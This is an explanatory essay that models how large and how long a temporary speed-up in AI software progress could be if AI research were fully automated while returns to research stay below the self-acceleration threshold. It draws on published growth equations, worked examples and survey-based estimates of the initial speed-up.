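# How large a temporary speed-up automated AI research could bring when it stays below the self-acceleration threshold

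## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems can increasingly do AI research themselves. They already write most of the code at the companies that build them, and those companies hope to hand over the rest. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation would build a cleverer successor and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Much of the later writing on automated AI research is about whether progress would keep accelerating in this way. Less attention has gone to the case where AI systems take over the research but progress does not keep accelerating, because each improvement is harder to find than the last and the better systems do not fully compensate. How much extra progress would the takeover still bring in that case, and how long would it last?

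No one has settled how large these temporary speed-ups could be. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that their size and duration "remain uncertain and merit further study". Their policy paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, does give a reason to expect a substantial effect. If there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or they worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a far larger or faster workforce ought to matter too. This inference is suggestive at best, because adding researchers may not help as much as removing them would hurt. The added researchers may duplicate each other's work or have to wait for the same computers.

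The usual name for AI improving AI, "recursive self-improvement", is too ambiguous to help much here. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvements, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The narrower term "temporary speed-up" means the whole episode of faster progress that follows when AI takes over the research but cannot keep progress accelerating.

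### Software, compute and full automation

AI systems improve through more compute and better software. More compute means more raw calculation, done by more or better chips. According to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the language model GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2's output was mostly incoherent. Software covers nearly everything else: the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the tools that let a finished model act as an agent. Training a model on human feedback, so that it behaves as an assistant instead of merely continuing a text, was a software advance.

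*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and that better training algorithms bring a further gain of about threefold a year. Multiplied together, the two rates give more than tenfold annual growth in "effective compute", the raw compute that developers would have needed to get the same result without new algorithms.

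A sudden abundance of research labour would improve software first, because a developer can use a better algorithm almost at once, while better chips have to be manufactured. For that reason, most analyses of the question hold compute fixed and let only software improve. This simplifies the analysis, but compute is currently growing too.

Full automation means that AI systems do all the research work that human researchers previously did at an AI developer. Being able to automate this work is not enough. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that a company could keep its human researchers after machines could do the same work at the same cost, because of regulation or because it is slow to change. Full automation sharply increases the amount of research labour, since a developer can run a great many copies of a model. The factor by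 which research labour rises is the labour jump, J. In the models that Cunningham and colleagues build, an intelligence explosion does not necessarily follow from full automation, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

### Two units that are easy to confuse

Forecasts of software progress often use orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, and two are a factor of a hundred. These forecasts are hard to interpret without knowing what is doubling.

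Training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given capability, is the easier quantity to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 2.8 OOMs of training efficiency, or one doubling about every nine months. Broader estimates are higher. The same paper collects figures of 3-fold, 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, the last two for all of model development rather than just the first stage of training, and Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of four and a half months. A doubling every six months, or fourfold a year, is within that range, and Forethought also settles on that rate.

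The software level, S, tracks how much useful research a workforce of AI researchers can get out of the same chips. One doubling of S helps research as much as running twice as many AI researchers. This convention comes from *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which counts any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as halving the cost of running the model would. S should grow faster than training efficiency, because better software tends to make models both cheaper to run and more capable, and S counts both gains. A reasonable working rate is one doubling of S every three months, or two for each doubling of training efficiency.

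At those rates, here is what the old pace, the rate of software progress before automation, delivers:

| Time at the old pace | Rise in software level S | Rise in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16-fold (1.2 OOMs) | 4-fold (0.6 OOMs) |
| 5 years | about 1,000,000-fold (6 OOMs) | about 1,000-fold (3 OOMs) |

A forecast of "five OOMs of software progress" means a little over four years of normal progress if it counts S, and more than eight if it counts training efficiency. The two-for-one exchange rate is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues find it frustrating that nobody knows how to weigh a cheaper model against a cleverer one, and note that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Years of normal progress are the safer unit where they are available, because they are the same under either measure.

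### Returns to research, and the threshold at 1

Whether progress runs away or fades depends on the returns, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research labour doubles. Labour is counted cumulatively because the present state of a technology depends on all the effort spent so far. Two hundred people working for a year count as twice the input of a hundred, but doubling the staff overnight does not double the technology overnight. Forethought gives a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so each doubling takes 50% longer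 than the one before. As the papers accumulate, r approaches about 0.63, because software doubles once for each tripling of cumulative work, and a tripling is about 1.6 doublings. If the second doubling had needed only three papers, it would have taken a month and a half, and progress would have sped up.

The self-acceleration threshold is r = 1. At that value, each doubling of software takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the pace stays constant. Successive doublings come faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. The threshold is 1 only because S measures software in units of researchers. If r is instead measured in training efficiency, and each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of S, the threshold is one half. This matters because the existing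 estimates for AI research come from training efficiency.

Chan and colleagues write that below the threshold, "diminishing returns dominate and AI progress fades over time". Here "fades" means that the percentage rate of growth falls. The software level keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows how much capability can still grow in this case, though it uses the letter r for something else, the exponent in the equation that relates the speed of progress to the current level of capability. The two numbers pass 1 together but are not in general equal. When Ord's exponent is one half, capability grows with the square of time, which is slower than any exponential but has no ceiling.

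Effective limits are the level beyond which software on fixed hardware cannot usefully improve. Progress could reach them whatever r was at the start. Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1 as progress nears these limits. Even a true runaway would therefore eventually slow down.

### A multiplier and a loop

Most inventions that help researchers give research a one-time speed-up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the photocopier as an example. The Xerox 914, released in 1959, was the first successful commercial copier to use plain paper. It saved scholars trips to the library, which made research permanently a little faster. It also sped up the work of Xerox's own staff, who were designing the next photocopier. This was technically a feedback loop, because copiers helped make better copiers, but it "fizzled out almost instantly". The feedback loop in AI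 research could in principle fizzle out too. The first generation of automated researchers might double the performance of the next, which might then find only a 1.5-fold improvement, so the burst of progress would start slowing immediately.

The copier shows that a feedback loop can exist and have almost no effect. It is a poor guide to how large a push AI could give, because it helped research only slightly, while a labour jump might multiply the research workforce many times over. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the general point using a different model that includes the delay before an improvement feeds back into research. In that model, more research effort or compute can speed up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. Rapid progress is therefore not proof of a runaway, which may look ordinary in its early stages.

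J and r can therefore vary independently. A thousandfold labour jump with r at 0.7 is below the threshold, like the photocopier, but has little else in common with it. The definitions in use don't quite fit such a case. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less, and they add that the software-driven kind requires acceleration that sustains itself. Their description alone does not imply that requirement, because a big enough jump could fit a couple of years of progress into a few months and then fade. Whether any realistic jump is that big is a quantitative question.

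### How to measure a temporary speed-up

Davidson and colleagues separate several features of a shift to AI-driven progress that people tend to lump together, including how suddenly it happens, how much faster progress is at first, whether progress then accelerates, and how fast it eventually becomes. If r is below 1, compute is fixed and the shift is sudden, progress is fastest at the start, so the initial speed-up is also the peak. The remaining questions are how far software advances before the pace returns to normal, and how far ahead of schedule it is by then.

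A worked example from Forethought illustrates the three measures. It sets r at 0.7 and assumes that the first doubling of S after full automation takes one month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. By comparison, the old pace was one doubling every three months, or 91 days.

The initial speed-up, f, is how many times faster software improves just after full automation than before it. Here f is roughly three. It is likely to be much smaller than the labour jump, because a thousand times as many researchers do not get results a thousand times as fast.

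We also need the total progress made before the pace falls back to the old rate of one doubling of S every 91 days. The first four doublings each take less than 91 days and the fifth takes more, so the speed-up ends a little after the fourth. By then S has risen about 16-fold (1.2 OOMs), which corresponds to 0.6 OOMs of training efficiency, or a year of normal progress in 200 days.

The third measure is the largest lead over the old trend, meaning how far software gets ahead of where the old pace would have put it. If software makes a year's progress in 200 days, its lead is about five and a half months. The lead peaks when the speed-up ends, because it grows while progress is faster than the old pace and shrinks once progress is slower. The old trend is hypothetical, though. Human researchers kept up their pace while companies kept adding staff and compute, so a comparison that freezes compute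 after automation but lets the old trend continue understates what automation contributes.

People usually quote the first of these figures, but on its own it is a poor guide to the other two. If the first doubling still takes one month but r rises from 0.7 to 0.9, which is still below the threshold, each doubling takes only 8% longer than the last. The faster pace then lasts for more than two years, S rises by about 4.5 OOMs, and the lead over the old trend reaches about a year and a half.

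## How a temporary speed-up fades and how much software progress it adds

A speed-up that begins at three times the old pace can last seven months or more than two years, depending on how much longer each doubling of software takes than the one before. To estimate this lengthening, writers on automated AI research usually borrow an equation from the economics of innovation. The economist Chad Jones published its basic form in 1995, and Cunningham and colleagues start their sequence of models from it. In Jones's model, progress depends on the number of researchers and how much they have already discovered. Each discovery leaves fewer easy ones, so growth slows if the number of researchers stays constant.

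### The growth law

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adapt this equation to an AI developer that has fully automated its research and gets no more compute. Leaving out the constants, and writing ∝ for "is proportional to", their model has three lines:

dS/dt ∝ R^λ × S^(1−β)

R ∝ L^α × C^(1−α)

L ∝ S

Here dS/dt is the speed at which the software level S rises, R is research input, L is research labour, and C is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant.

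The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much researchers get in each other's way when they work at the same time, which economists call "stepping on toes". Two teams may try the same idea, and some steps have to wait for others. If λ were 1, doubling the research input would double the speed of progress. Davidson and Houlden use 0.6, so doubling the input makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent α (alpha) is the weight of labour, relative to compute, in research. At Davidson and Houlden's value of 0.5, doubling the labour while compute stays the same raises research input about 1.4-fold. Combining labour and compute this way assumes that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing compute, which they flag as important. Multiplying λ by α gives the parallel-labour exponent, p, which is 0.3, so doubling the workforce speeds up software progress by about 23%.

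The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If research input stays the same, each doubling of S multiplies the percentage growth rate of software by 2^(−β). At β = 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29% with each doubling.

The last line, L ∝ S, closes the feedback loop. Once AI systems do all the research, better software provides more research labour. This relation is almost true by definition, because S measures software in units of research labour.

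Each doubling of S therefore enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^p, and uses up easy improvements, which multiplies it by 2^(−β). Together, these effects multiply the pace by 2^(−δ), where the slowdown exponent δ (delta) is β − p. Since r is p/β, δ also equals p(1/r − 1). If p is 0.3 and β is 0.5, the larger workforce raises the pace by 23%, and the loss of easy improvements then cuts that higher pace by 29%. The pace falls by 13% overall, so each doubling of software takes about 15% longer than the last.

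Everything else in the model collapses into one number, the growth rate just after full automation, g₁. If S is 1 at that moment, the whole law becomes

dS/dt = g₁ × S^(1−δ)

and g₁ is f times the old pace. A doubling every three months is a continuous growth rate of about 2.8 a year, so an initial speed-up of 8 gives a g₁ of about 22 a year.

When r is below 1, δ is positive and the pace falls. When r is 1, δ is zero, and when r is above 1, δ is negative and doublings get shorter. Chan and colleagues work through an accelerating case, using the same law without the compute term. They average published estimates for three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so δ is −0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. A λ above 1 is strange because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, the reverse of stepping on toes. The separate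 exponents are evidently hard to estimate, and Davidson and Houlden treat the ratio r as better supported by evidence than its components.

In Forethought's example with r at 0.7, each doubling took 35% longer than the last. The example ignored both stepping on toes and the need for compute, which amounts to setting p at 1. With p at 0.3, the same r makes each doubling only 9% longer. Weak returns to extra researchers appear to make the speed-up last longer because the comparison holds r fixed. If hiring more people did little to speed up past research, and software still improved as fast as it did, then improvements can't have been getting harder to find very quickly, so β must be low.

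When p is below 1, software doubles exactly r times for each doubling of cumulative labour only while labour grows at a steady percentage rate, as the human workforce roughly did in the period the estimates come from. After a sudden jump in labour, r alone no longer determines the path of software, so the full equation is needed.

### Why each halving takes twice as long

The equation has an exact solution. Gathering the terms in S on one side and integrating gives S^δ = 1 + δg₁t, where t is the time since full automation. So S^δ rises in a straight line, and

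S = (1 + δg₁t)^(1/δ)

The pace of progress, meaning the percentage growth rate of S, is then

g₁ / (1 + δg₁t)

The growth-economics paper *When economic growth is less than exponential* (Groth, Koch and Steger, 2009) derives the same curve from one condition, that the growth rate shrinks at a rate proportional to the growth rate itself. It calls the constant of proportion the "damping coefficient", which is δ here. The totals, durations and leads over the old trend given from here on are calculated from these published equations, and neither paper reports them.

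The pace has halved once when 1 + δg₁t reaches 2, twice when it reaches 4, and three times when it reaches 8, so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. But each halving always takes the same amount of software progress, 1/δ doublings of S. If δ is 0.2, that is five doublings.

In this model, each halving of the pace of software progress takes twice as long as the one before, so each interval adds as many doublings as the last and the total has no upper limit. If the pace instead halved at equal intervals, as the activity of a radioactive sample does, the total would be finite.

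Groth and colleagues wrote their paper partly to correct the habit of treating anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation. They quote a claim that, with a constant population and weak spillovers between ideas, "the development of the economy grinds to a halt". Their solution shows that it need not. They fitted the curve to income per head in rich countries after the Second World War and got a damping coefficient of 0.17 for the UK, where growth began at 2.3% a year in 1951, and 1.43 for Germany, where it began at 12.4%. The curve fitted remarkably well, although they do not claim that it is better than the usual account, in which growth settles at a constant rate. The fit shows that growth can fade for decades without stopping, but it is weak evidence about AI research because it comes from slow-growing economies.

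Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, integrates a closely related equation to express the slowdown in terms of cumulative research instead of time. Each 1% added to cumulative research, after discounting duplicated effort, changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, which is a 0.4% fall at r = 0.6. The growth rate depends on how much research has already taken place, so a developer that works faster also reaches the harder problems sooner.

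The lack of a ceiling on software progress is partly an artefact of the model. Ord points out that diminishing returns alone can never stop progress in models of this type, because the equation treats every doubling the same, however advanced the software already is. Real software has effective limits, and r would fall as software approached them.

Ord's exponent r is the number written above as 1 − δ. If the returns to research are 0.6 and p is 0.3, r is 0.8, and capability grows with the fifth power of time. A reader who mistook that 0.8 for the returns to research would expect an eightfold initial speed-up to add 12 OOMs of S instead of the correct 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the same number the total elasticity and describe values below 1 as "fizzling out".

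### How much the feedback multiplies a labour jump

The temporary speed-up ends when the pace has fallen by a factor of f, back to where it was before automation. The pace falls in proportion to S^δ, so this happens when

S = f^(1/δ)

The next step is to connect f to the labour jump. If p stays constant over the whole jump, multiplying the researchers by J multiplies the pace by J^p. Substituting f = J^p gives J^(p/δ), and since δ is p(1/r − 1), p cancels out. By the time the old pace returns, software has grown by a factor of

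J^(r/(1−r))

So the size of the labour jump and the returns to research determine how much software progress the speed-up brings, and the parallel-labour exponent affects how long that progress takes.

To see what the feedback contributes, suppose labour jumped by a factor of J and then stayed constant, as it might if a company expanded its research staff overnight but never let them benefit from the better software they produced. Progress would start at J^p times the old pace. Each doubling of software would then multiply the pace by 2^(−β) instead of 2^(−δ), a faster fade, because nothing would offset the growing difficulty of the work. The old pace would return when software had grown by a factor of f^(1/β), which is J^r.

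The exponent is r/(1−r) with feedback and r without it. The ratio between them is 1/(1−r), which equals the infinite series 1 + r + r² + r³ + …, where each term stands for one round of feedback. If labour jumps 1,024-fold, or ten doublings, and returns are 0.6, the extra labour brings six doublings of software before the pace returns to normal. Those six doublings are worth six more doublings of labour, which bring 3.6 more doublings of software, and later rounds bring about 2.2, then 1.3, then 0.8. The full series adds up to 15 doublings, two and a half times the original six. The rounds actually overlap from the first day, since every improvement goes straight back into research, but adding them up separately gives the right total.

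This is why r matters so much even below the threshold. Feedback multiplies the number of software doublings that a labour jump brings by two at r = 0.5, by five at 0.8, and by ten at 0.9. At r = 1, each round of feedback adds as much progress as the last, so the sum is infinite and the pace never returns to normal.

### A worked case

Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2, so progress accelerates at first. Doubling only β, to 0.5, gives a case below the threshold, with p = 0.3, r = 0.6 and δ = 0.2.

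For the labour jump, a convenient value is 1,024. It is close to what Davidson and Houlden mean by full automation, which is AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Counted simply as extra workers, that is a 900-fold jump. Raising 1,024 to the power 0.3 gives an initial speed-up of 8, which is also their median guess from several other kinds of evidence. The old doubling time for S is three months. The speed-up then unfolds as follows:

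| Pace, compared with the old pace | Months since full automation | Rise in software level S | Years of normal software progress | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times | 2.7 | 5 doublings (1.5 OOMs) | 1.25 | 1.0 years |
| 2 times | 8.1 | 10 doublings (3 OOMs) | 2.5 | 1.8 years |
| The same | 18.9 | 15 doublings (4.5 OOMs) | 3.75 | 2.2 years |
| Half | 40.6 | 20 doublings (6 OOMs) | 5 | 1.6 years |

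Most of the speed-up comes early. Software makes the first year's worth of normal progress in two months, the second in another three and a half, and the third in another six. By the end of the first calendar year, S has risen by about 3.7 OOMs, or three years of normal progress, and software is improving only about one and a half times as fast as normal.

Without feedback, the same jump would produce only six doublings, or 1.8 OOMs of S, and the pace would return to its old level in under eight months. Feedback slows this decline without raising the initial speed, so the speed-up lasts more than a year and a half.

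Software progress gets at most about 2.2 years ahead of the old trend. If the old trend somehow continued unchanged, even without more compute, it would catch up about six years after full automation.

These figures are in years of software progress, each of which equals less than a year of overall AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that better software accounted for half of recent progress and more compute for the other half, so three years of software progress in one year equals a year and a half of overall progress at the recent rate. A developer whose compute had stopped growing would therefore have progressed only one and a half times as fast overall as before, averaged over that first year. Their headline results are in years of overall progress, so a reader has to double them before comparing them with years of software progress.

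The 4.5 OOMs of S correspond to about 2.3 OOMs of training efficiency. When the speed-up ends, developers could therefore train a model of a given capability with roughly 1/180 of the compute it took at full automation. The first year accounts for 1.8 of those OOMs.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation moves forward one doubling at a time, making each 2^δ times as long as the last. With the same inputs, it returns to the old pace after 17.7 months, compared with 18.9 in the smooth solution. The results differ because the simulation runs each doubling entirely at its starting speed, so it slows down slightly late. This difference hardly matters compared with the uncertainty about r.

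### How the total depends on returns to research

The next table repeats the calculation for four values of r, keeping the labour jump at 1,024 and p at 0.3, so the initial speed-up is still 8. Gains are in OOMs of S, with OOMs of training efficiency in brackets.

| r | δ | Gain in the first year | Gain before the old pace returns | The same without feedback | Time until the old pace returns | Largest lead over the old trend |
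|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 2.3 (1.2) | 2.0 (1.0) | 1.2 (0.6) | 8 months | 1.0 years |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.7 (1.8) | 4.5 (2.3) | 1.8 (0.9) | 19 months | 2.2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.075 | 5.7 (2.8) | 12 (6) | 2.4 (1.2) | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 7.2 (3.6) | 27 (13.5) | 2.7 (1.4) | 9.5 years | 13 years |

At r = 0.4, the speed-up lasts eight months. Software keeps improving for the remaining four months of the first year, though more slowly than before automation, so the gain over the full year is larger than the gain during the speed-up.

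All four values of r are plausible. Tadepalli's simulations vary the inputs over the range of published evidence and give a median of 0.99 for the returns that limit progress, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 2.21. Because the median is so close to the threshold, the steep part of the table, from 0.8 upwards, deserves as much attention as the rest.

The first-year gain is much less sensitive to r than the total gain. As r rises from 0.4 to 0.9, the first-year gain roughly triples, from about 1.9 years of normal software progress to 6, while the total rises more than thirteenfold. The first-year gains differ less because all four cases start at the same speed and need time to diverge. Even at the threshold, where the pace would stay at eight times the old one, the first year would bring 9.6 OOMs of S, or eight years of progress. A useful estimate of progress within a year of full automation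 therefore doesn't require a precise value of r, but an estimate of where software would end up does.

In the column without feedback, raising r from 0.4 to 0.9 increases the total only from 1.2 to 2.7 OOMs of S. Nearly all of the spread in the totals with feedback therefore comes from the factor 1/(1−r), which rises steeply as r approaches 1.

The larger totals also depend most on the assumptions least likely to last. The 27 OOMs in the bottom row are not a credible forecast. They correspond to 13.5 OOMs of training efficiency, while Davidson and Houlden guess that between 6 and 16 remain before software reaches its effective limits, and r would fall well before that point. For comparison, seven years of work on matching GPT-2 brought only 2.8 OOMs of training efficiency. The speed-up in that row would also take nine and a half years, and compute is very unlikely to stay constant for that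 long.

Even the estimate of 12 OOMs at r = 0.8 depends on δ staying constant over 40 doublings. Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would, which is that some kinds of software improvement have low ceilings. For example, if the low-level code that runs a model already achieves 50% of what the chips can do, it can only get twice as good. Progress that relies on such improvements would be fast at first and then stall, unless researchers also found ways to speed up the parts with more room to grow. The smaller totals are safer because they require the equation to hold over fewer doublings.

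### Why a bigger initial speed-up adds less than it seems

In the base case, each doubling of the initial speed-up f adds five doublings of S, or 1.5 OOMs, to the total. Davidson and Houlden use 2, 8 and 32 as the lower bound, median and upper bound for f. These speed-ups bring 1.5, 4.5 and 7.5 OOMs of S, respectively, before the old pace returns. Because the number of years of progress depends on the logarithm of f, a sixteenfold difference in f makes a fivefold difference in years, from 1.25 to 6.25.

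Returns to research, r, affect the total more strongly than the initial speed-up, f. The number of doublings is log₂(f)/δ, so halving δ adds as much as squaring f. Raising r from 0.6 to 0.75 halves δ, from 0.2 to 0.1. The initial speed-up would have to rise from 8 to 64 to give the same total with r still at 0.6.

A faster start also does little to prolong the speed-up. At r = 0.6, the old pace returns after about 11 months if f is 2, 19 months if f is 8, and 21 months if f is 32. It would never take longer than 21.6 months, however large f was, because as f grows, the 1 in the denominator of the pace formula becomes negligible and the pace approaches 1/(δt), which does not contain f. After a year or so, two developers that started at very different speeds would be improving their software at similar percentage rates, though the one that started faster would have much better software.

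The effect of f is slightly weaker still in the first year. Raising f from 8 to 32 quadruples the initial speed but increases first-year progress by about 70%, from three years' worth to a little over five. About three-quarters of the extra progress comes in the first three months.

The effect of the parallel-labour exponent p depends on whether one starts from an estimate of the labour jump or of the initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden vary p from 0.15 to 0.6. If labour jumps 1,024-fold and r is 0.6, software gains 15 doublings for any p in that range. When p is 0.15, progress starts at 2.8 times the old pace and the 15 doublings take 28 months. When p is 0.6, progress starts at 64 times the old pace and they take less than 11 months.

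An estimate of the initial speed-up f, perhaps from a survey of researchers, still leaves the total software gain very uncertain, because the total also depends on p. If f is 8 and p is 0.15, software gains 30 doublings, or 9 OOMs of S, before the old pace returns. At p = 0.6, it gains 7.5 doublings, or 2.3 OOMs. Extra researchers help less when p is lower, so an eightfold speed-up implies a workforce about a million times larger at p = 0.15, but only 32 times larger at p = 0.6.

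A constant p is doubtful for jumps this big. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than anything in these tables. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that only a limited number of researchers can usefully work at any given time. Past that limit, J^p overstates the initial speed-up. The feedback from better software would also weaken, because most of the researchers it added would have nothing useful to do. In the extreme case where none of the additional labour helped, an initial speed-up of 8 would bring six doublings of S instead of 15.

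## How large the initial speed-up from automated researchers could be

The worked cases so far assumed a labour jump (J) of about a thousand and an initial speed-up (f) of 8. No one has measured either number, because no developer has fully automated its research. Estimates of J come from calculating how many AI researchers a developer's chips could run, and estimates of f come mostly from asking people what such a workforce would achieve. Another kind of evidence appeared in 2026, when AI companies began to publish how much of their research AI does and METR measured how fast one of them was improving its models.

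### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the number of tokens a developer can generate in a day by the number that corresponds to one researcher's day of work. Tokens are the word fragments that language models write in. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. For a day's work they use 500,000 tokens, the average that models produced on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million automated researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for the 500,000 figure being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

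The labour jump, J, also depends on how many people the AI systems replace. Chan and colleagues say only that leading companies employ thousands of researchers. If a company employed 2,000 researchers, J would be 10,000, with a range from 1,000 to 100,000.

These figures are for what the chips could support, which is probably more than a company would use. They assume that all of OpenAI's capacity goes to research, with none left for paying customers, and that a model as good as a human expert would need about as much compute to run as today's models. The 500,000 tokens are what a model used in up to eight hours, whether or not it did a good day's work.

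Davidson and Houlden don't estimate J. They point out that a company could automate its research by replacing each person with one slightly better AI system, which would add little labour, or with a million far better ones, so how much faster progress would be depends on the case chosen. They choose the 900-fold jump already described, with 30 systems per researcher at 30 times human speed. In their illustration, 30,000 such systems do as much thinking as 900,000 people. At Chan and colleagues' central estimate, running them would take less than 5% of OpenAI's capacity, so a 900-fold jump looks modest for a company of that size.

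### Why 900 times the labour gives about 15 times the progress

Multiplying research labour by 900 would multiply progress by 900 only if research needed nothing but labour and researchers never got in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden's growth equation adjusts for both problems with the exponents α (0.5, for the need for compute) and λ (0.6, for stepping on toes).

Both discounts apply to extra copies, so 30 times as many researchers speed up progress by a factor of 30^(0.5 × 0.6) = 30^0.3, or 2.8. Only the first discount applies to extra speed, so researchers who think 30 times as fast speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Multiplying the two factors gives an initial speed-up of about 15.

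One researcher who thinks 30 times as fast would get more done than a team of 30, because much of research consists of steps that each depend on the one before. The team cannot start the tenth step until someone has finished the ninth, and two of its members may spend a week on the same idea. The fast researcher does the thinking for every step in a thirtieth of the time and duplicates nobody's work. Experiments take as long as before, however, so research as a whole speeds up by much less than 30 times.

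The initial speed-up therefore depends on how much of the labour jump comes from more copies and how much from faster thinking, as well as on the jump's size. Under the same exponents, 900 copies working at human speed would make progress 7.7 times as fast, while a staff of the original size thinking 900 times as fast would make it 30 times as fast. The base case in the previous section applied the exponent for copies to the whole jump, which gave an initial speed-up of 8. An initial speed-up of 15 would raise the total gain in that case from 4.5 to 5.9 OOMs of software level S, or from 3.75 to about 4.9 years of normal software progress.

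With the same exponents, the uncertainty in Chan and colleagues' head count leads to much less uncertainty in the initial speed-up, f. If all the additional researchers are copies working at human speed, increasing labour by a factor of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 gives an f of about 8, 16 or 32, so a hundredfold range in labour produces a fourfold range in f. The assumption of a constant exponent is least trustworthy for the largest increases.

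The choice of α is a bigger problem. With λ still at 0.6, Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold jump gives an initial speed-up of 5 if α is 0.3 and 45 if α is 0.7. The figure of 15 depends on a plausible guess about the role of compute, so it can't be much more reliable than that guess.

### What researchers expect

Davidson and Houlden therefore look for estimates that do not depend on their equation. One comes from a survey in which five AI researchers, given the same definition of full automation, estimated how much faster AI progress would become. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Software accounts for about half of overall AI progress, so Davidson and Houlden double this figure to get a tenfold speed-up in software. Doubling is exact only if compute has stopped growing. If compute kept growing at the same rate as before, the software speed-up would be 9 times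 instead of 10.

The five researchers also estimated the gain from each source separately, such as fewer bugs or more use of small experiments. Combined, these estimates implied a speed-up of 14 times for AI progress as a whole, or 28 times for software, almost three times as high as their first answers. They may have thought of benefits they had missed the first time. But the gains also overlap, since a researcher who makes fewer mistakes has fewer experiments to repeat, so combining them can count the same benefit twice.

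Other estimates come from the work behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of automated AI research that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The project asked AI researchers how much more slowly they would make progress with a tenth of their compute, and their answer was about 40%. That is a small loss for so large a cut, equivalent to about 14% for each halving of compute, and it suggests that many automated researchers sharing the same chips could each still get a lot done. Combined with a few other assumptions, it implies that software would improve 21 times as fast. But this applies the researchers' answer to much larger cuts than they were asked about. They imagined having a tenth of their compute, whereas Davidson and Houlden's automated researchers would each have a thirtieth, and only a nine-hundredth for each hour's worth of human thinking.

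*AI 2027* also adds up the effects of specific improvements that abundant labour would allow: smaller experiments, better choice and design of experiments, and less wasted compute. It still finds large gains after allowing for the limited supply of chips. It forecasts a fivefold speed-up from a "superhuman coder", which matches the best human programmers but has weaker judgement about research. For a "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human researchers in everything, it forecasts a 417-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden think their version of full automation is probably closer to the coder. The gap between the two forecasts comes largely from research judgement, which counting researchers does not measure.

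Davidson and Houlden suggest a more extreme version of Chan and colleagues' thought experiment, with 30 times fewer researchers at a leading developer, each thinking 30 times more slowly. A staff of 1,000 would shrink to 33 people who each took a month to do a day's work. Davidson and Houlden do not estimate the speed-up this implies. Under their equation, the shrunken laboratory would work at a fifteenth of its present pace, but many people may expect it to do much worse. Even if it did, that would not show that f is above 15. The 33 slow researchers might leave most of the chips idle, so cutting labour could slow research by a larger factor than 900 times the labour would speed it up with the existing chips.

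| Line of evidence | Initial speed-up of software |
|---|---|
| Five researchers, asked for the total | 10 times |
| The same five, asked about each source of gain | 28 times |
| Interviews about working with a tenth of the compute | 21 times |
| Adding up specific gains | 5 times for a superhuman coder, 417 times for a superhuman AI researcher |
| A laboratory with fewer, slower staff | Large, but no number |
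| Growth equation with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 | 15 times |

Davidson and Houlden base their range of 2 to 32 and median of 8 on this evidence. They spread the probability evenly over doublings, so f is as likely to lie between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. The geometric mean of the estimates of 10, 15, 21 and 28 is about 17, roughly twice their median. They chose a lower median because the methods may overestimate f, especially since weaker AI systems will have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

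The four estimates are less reliable than their agreement to within a factor of three suggests. All are forecasts about a kind of workforce that nobody has managed, and the survey had only five respondents, whose answers differed by a factor of ten. Several estimates also share assumptions, either that software makes up half of AI progress or about how much compute matters to research, so an error in one assumption would shift all the estimates that rely on it. Davidson and Houlden themselves write of "massive uncertainty", and the range is best read as a considered guess.

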